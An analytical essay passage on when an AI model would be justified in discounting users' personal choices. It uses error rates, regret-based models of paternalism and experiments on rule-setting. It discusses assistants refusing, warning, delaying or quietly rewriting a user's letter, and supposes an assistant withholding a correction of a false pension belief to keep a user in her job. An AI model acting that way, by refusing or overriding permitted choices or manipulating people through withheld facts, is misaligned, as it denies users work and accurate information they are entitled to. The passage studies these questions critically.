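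Mild responses also make strong ones harder to justify afterwards. If 100 of 1,000 users are acting on a false belief and one sentence corrects 90 of them, only 10 of the 910 who still want to go ahead are mistaken, so the base rate drops from 10% to about 1%. Where C is three times B, as it is for the refusal in the table, the s/f needed rises from 27 to 270. The drop would be smaller if many mistaken users ignored the sentence, but an assistant that treats persistence as a sign of poor judgment may be wrong, because users who persist may be less likely to be mistaken.

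People who set rules for others don't seem to relax strong measures when they can also use mild ones. Grossmann (2026, *Paternalism and Deliberation*) told American participants about a game with 25 boxes. Each box a player opened earned $20, except one random box that wiped out all the winnings. Participants could cap the number of boxes a player was allowed to open, and some could also make the player wait a day before deciding. Caps were no looser when participants imposed the wait, or when the experiment itself gave players an extra day. Participants expected the extra day to make players take less risk but to reduce their errors only slightly, so keeping the cap may have seemed reasonable. A developer who lets an assistant delay an email should still check that it doesn't also refuse to send it.

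### False beliefs and disputed ends

An assistant that can check a claim against the staff handbook might detect 95% of false beliefs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Its s/f would be 95, high enough to justify even the last response in the table. But the assistant can usually correct a false belief in a sentence, after which the stronger responses would add little.

Verdicts on a user's means to a goal are likely to be less accurate, because they depend on forecasts. If a model detected 60% of mistaken choices and wrongly objected to 20% of sound ones, s/f would be 3. If 10% of choices were mistaken, its objections would be right 25% of the time, which is below the table's threshold for a warning.

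When people disagree about what a choice should achieve, the error rates depend on whose standard defines a mistake. For example, an assistant might object to 300 of 1,000 people's plans to leave work to care for a parent. Judged by financial security, 400 of the plans might be mistakes, including 280 of the 300 it objected to. The assistant would then have a detection rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 3%, and 93% of its objections would be right. Judged by what the carers themselves value, perhaps only 50 plans would be mistakes, including 25 of the 300. The same 300 objections would then give a detection rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 29%, and only 8% of them would be right.

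Using the carers' own values as the standard would measure only how well the assistant judges whether their choices serve those values. Without an agreed standard for judging the values themselves, we can't calculate a detection rate or false-alarm rate to put into the formula. A cautious developer could require verdicts to meet the condition under every standard that reasonable people hold, but on a question like care versus career, that would rule out discounting almost entirely.

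### Economists' models of paternalism

*The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (Manski and Sheshinski, 2023) examines when a government should limit the options of people who choose badly. It compares free choice with a mandate that gives everyone the same option. The analysis assumes that people have stable preferences, that a planner can add up different people's welfare, and that offering more options costs nothing.

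Manski and Sheshinski measure a policy by its regret, which is how far it falls short of giving everyone their best option. For each option, they multiply how much worse it is than a person's best option by the probability that she ends up with it. They then add up the results for each person and average over everyone. Frequent small errors can therefore matter less than rare disastrous ones. They complain that behavioural economists have mostly counted errors without measuring how much harm they do, and most tests of language models' verdicts also leave out the harm.

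If people's choices have nothing to do with their preferences, the best mandate always does at least as well as free choice. But people don't have to choose very well for free choice to do better. Suppose staying in work is best for 60% of people, resigning is best for 40%, and all wrong choices are equally bad. A mandate to stay is right for 60% of people. If people choose correctly with probability α and otherwise toss a coin, free choice is right for a share (1 + α)/2 of them, which is more than 60% when α is above 20%.

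An assistant can judge users individually, so it isn't limited to one answer for everyone. But like the planner, it often knows less about people than they know about themselves. Manski and Sheshinski give the example of medical guidelines, which use fewer facts about a patient than her doctor can see. Following the guideline can still lead to better decisions if doctors use the extra facts badly. Manski and Sheshinski cite a long line of research in which statistical formulas predicted illness better than clinicians did, even when the clinicians had more information.

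Manski and Sheshinski point out that the research compared predictions, whereas the right treatment also depends on what the patient wants. This limits how far the research supports the argument that the woman's private knowledge doesn't guarantee she will decide better than an assistant. An assistant might forecast her father's health better than she can and still be worse at deciding whether she should resign.

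Someone can also hold a badly wrong belief and still choose correctly. If a doctor puts a patient's risk of illness at 9% when it is really 3%, but treatment is worthwhile only above 10%, he is right not to treat. If the woman thinks her father will live for six years when he will live for four, and she would resign for anything over two years, her error doesn't make resigning a mistake. An assistant that objected to every choice based on a false belief would raise many false alarms.

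The average outcome of each option may be a poor guide to how well people choose. Suppose that staying would work out for 60% of people and resigning for 50%. By Manski and Sheshinski's calculation, free choice could work out for anywhere between 10% and 100% of them, depending on whether people tend to pick the option that suits them. Worse judgment also doesn't always call for fewer options. In a simulation with three shops on a line, offering all three was better than offering a particular two when people chose either nearly at random or very well, but worse when they chose moderately well.

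In Grossmann's model in *Knowledge and Freedom*, the person who intervenes can give her own preferences a weight φ, leaving 1 − φ for the chooser's. When choosers make no mistakes, she imposes her own preference only if φ is at least one half. When they do make mistakes, she counts a mistake that leads away from her preferred option as a loss of 1 and a mistake that leads towards it as a loss of only 1 − 2φ.

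With φ at 0.3, that loss is 0.4. An assistant this skewed towards careers would treat a daughter's mistake in staying in her job as less than half as serious as a mistake in resigning. Skew can therefore distort the estimates of B and C as well as the verdict. A developer who asked the assistant to estimate them would build the same skew into the threshold meant to guard against it.

The model also predicts that some people will withhold information when ignorance leads others towards the option the withholders favour. In Grossmann's experiment, participants who withheld information tended to expect the choosers' mistakes to lead to the outcome they themselves preferred, although only about 3.3% of participants seemed to withhold it strategically. An assistant could similarly choose not to correct the woman's false belief that she would forfeit her whole pension, because the belief keeps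 her in her job.

### When nobody knows the rates

Nobody has measured the base rate for personal decisions, and the available error rates come mostly from old models and Reddit posts. A developer might only be able to place the base rate between 5% and 20%, the detection rate between 60% and 80%, and the false-alarm rate between 5% and 15%. The probability that an objection is right could then be anywhere from 17% to 80%.

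Averaging such probabilities can give the wrong answer. If the base rate is again 10%, the detection rate is 70%, and the false-alarm rate is equally likely to be 2% or 22%, an objection would be right 80% of the time in the first case and 26% in the second. The average is 53%, which seems to justify discounting when B equals C. But the assistant would object to many more people at the higher rate, so that case should get more weight. Per 1,000 users, it would object to 70 mistaken choices at either rate, and to 18 or 198 sound ones, an average of 108. The developer should instead average the false-alarm rates, which gives 12% and again means an objection would be right 39% of the time.

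Often there is no good basis for assigning probabilities. Manski and Sheshinski think planners rarely know enough to find the best policy, and recommend rules designed for uncertainty. One is maximin, which means choosing the policy with the least bad worst case. Another is minimax regret, which means choosing the policy with the smallest maximum shortfall from the best alternative.

Maximin and minimax regret can disagree. If B and C are both 1 and the false-alarm rate is somewhere between 2% and 10%, discounting could gain 52 points per 1,000 users or lose 20. Maximin favours leaving choices alone, since that can't lose anything. Minimax regret favours discounting, because the developer could lose at most 20 points by discounting but could miss out on 52 by leaving choices alone. If the false-alarm rate could be as high as 22%, discounting could lose 128 points, and both rules favour leaving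 choices alone.

Better tests would narrow the ranges, but establishing a low false-alarm rate takes a lot of evidence. An assistant that raised no false alarms about 100 sound choices could still have a true rate of nearly 3%, at the usual 95% confidence limit. To show that the rate is below 2.6%, researchers would need about 114 sound choices without a false alarm, and as many again for each group whose rate might differ.

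### Working with rough costs

Even if nobody can measure B and C exactly, the developer can start from the error rates and work out which ratios of C to B would make discounting worthwhile. If 10% of choices are mistaken, and the model detects 70% of those and wrongly flags 12% of the rest, C/B has to be below about 0.65. To defend refusals at those rates, the developer would have to claim that a wrongful refusal does less than two thirds as much harm as a correct refusal does good. That may be plausible for a user who can write her own letter in ten minutes, but it is much less plausible for a user who can't read the form he has to submit tomorrow.

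Rough ranges for the error rates can also settle some cases. With the wide ranges in the previous section, the highest ratio of harm to benefit that could justify discounting a choice is between about 0.2 and 4. Quietly writing a different letter is therefore unjustified if its harm is ten times its benefit, and a comment is justified if its harm is a tenth of its benefit. Better measurements are needed only for responses with ratios within that range, which probably include many warnings.

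Doctors sometimes weigh harm against benefit by asking how many unnecessary biopsies they would accept to find one cancer. A developer could similarly ask users how many people an assistant may wrongly warn for each person it rightly warns. Someone who answers "two" sets C/B at one half. The assistant in the example wrongly warns roughly 1.5 people for each one it rightly warns, which would be acceptable to that user but not to someone who answers "one". The developer should ask family-minded users separately, since they would receive more of the wrong warnings.

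Some harms may not be comparable on a common scale, and some philosophers think that no level of accuracy could justify overriding an informed choice. For them, meeting the condition would not be enough to justify discounting a choice. They could still use the condition against a developer who claims that overriding users is for their own good, because if it isn't met, the policy does users more harm than good even by the developer's own estimate of the harms.
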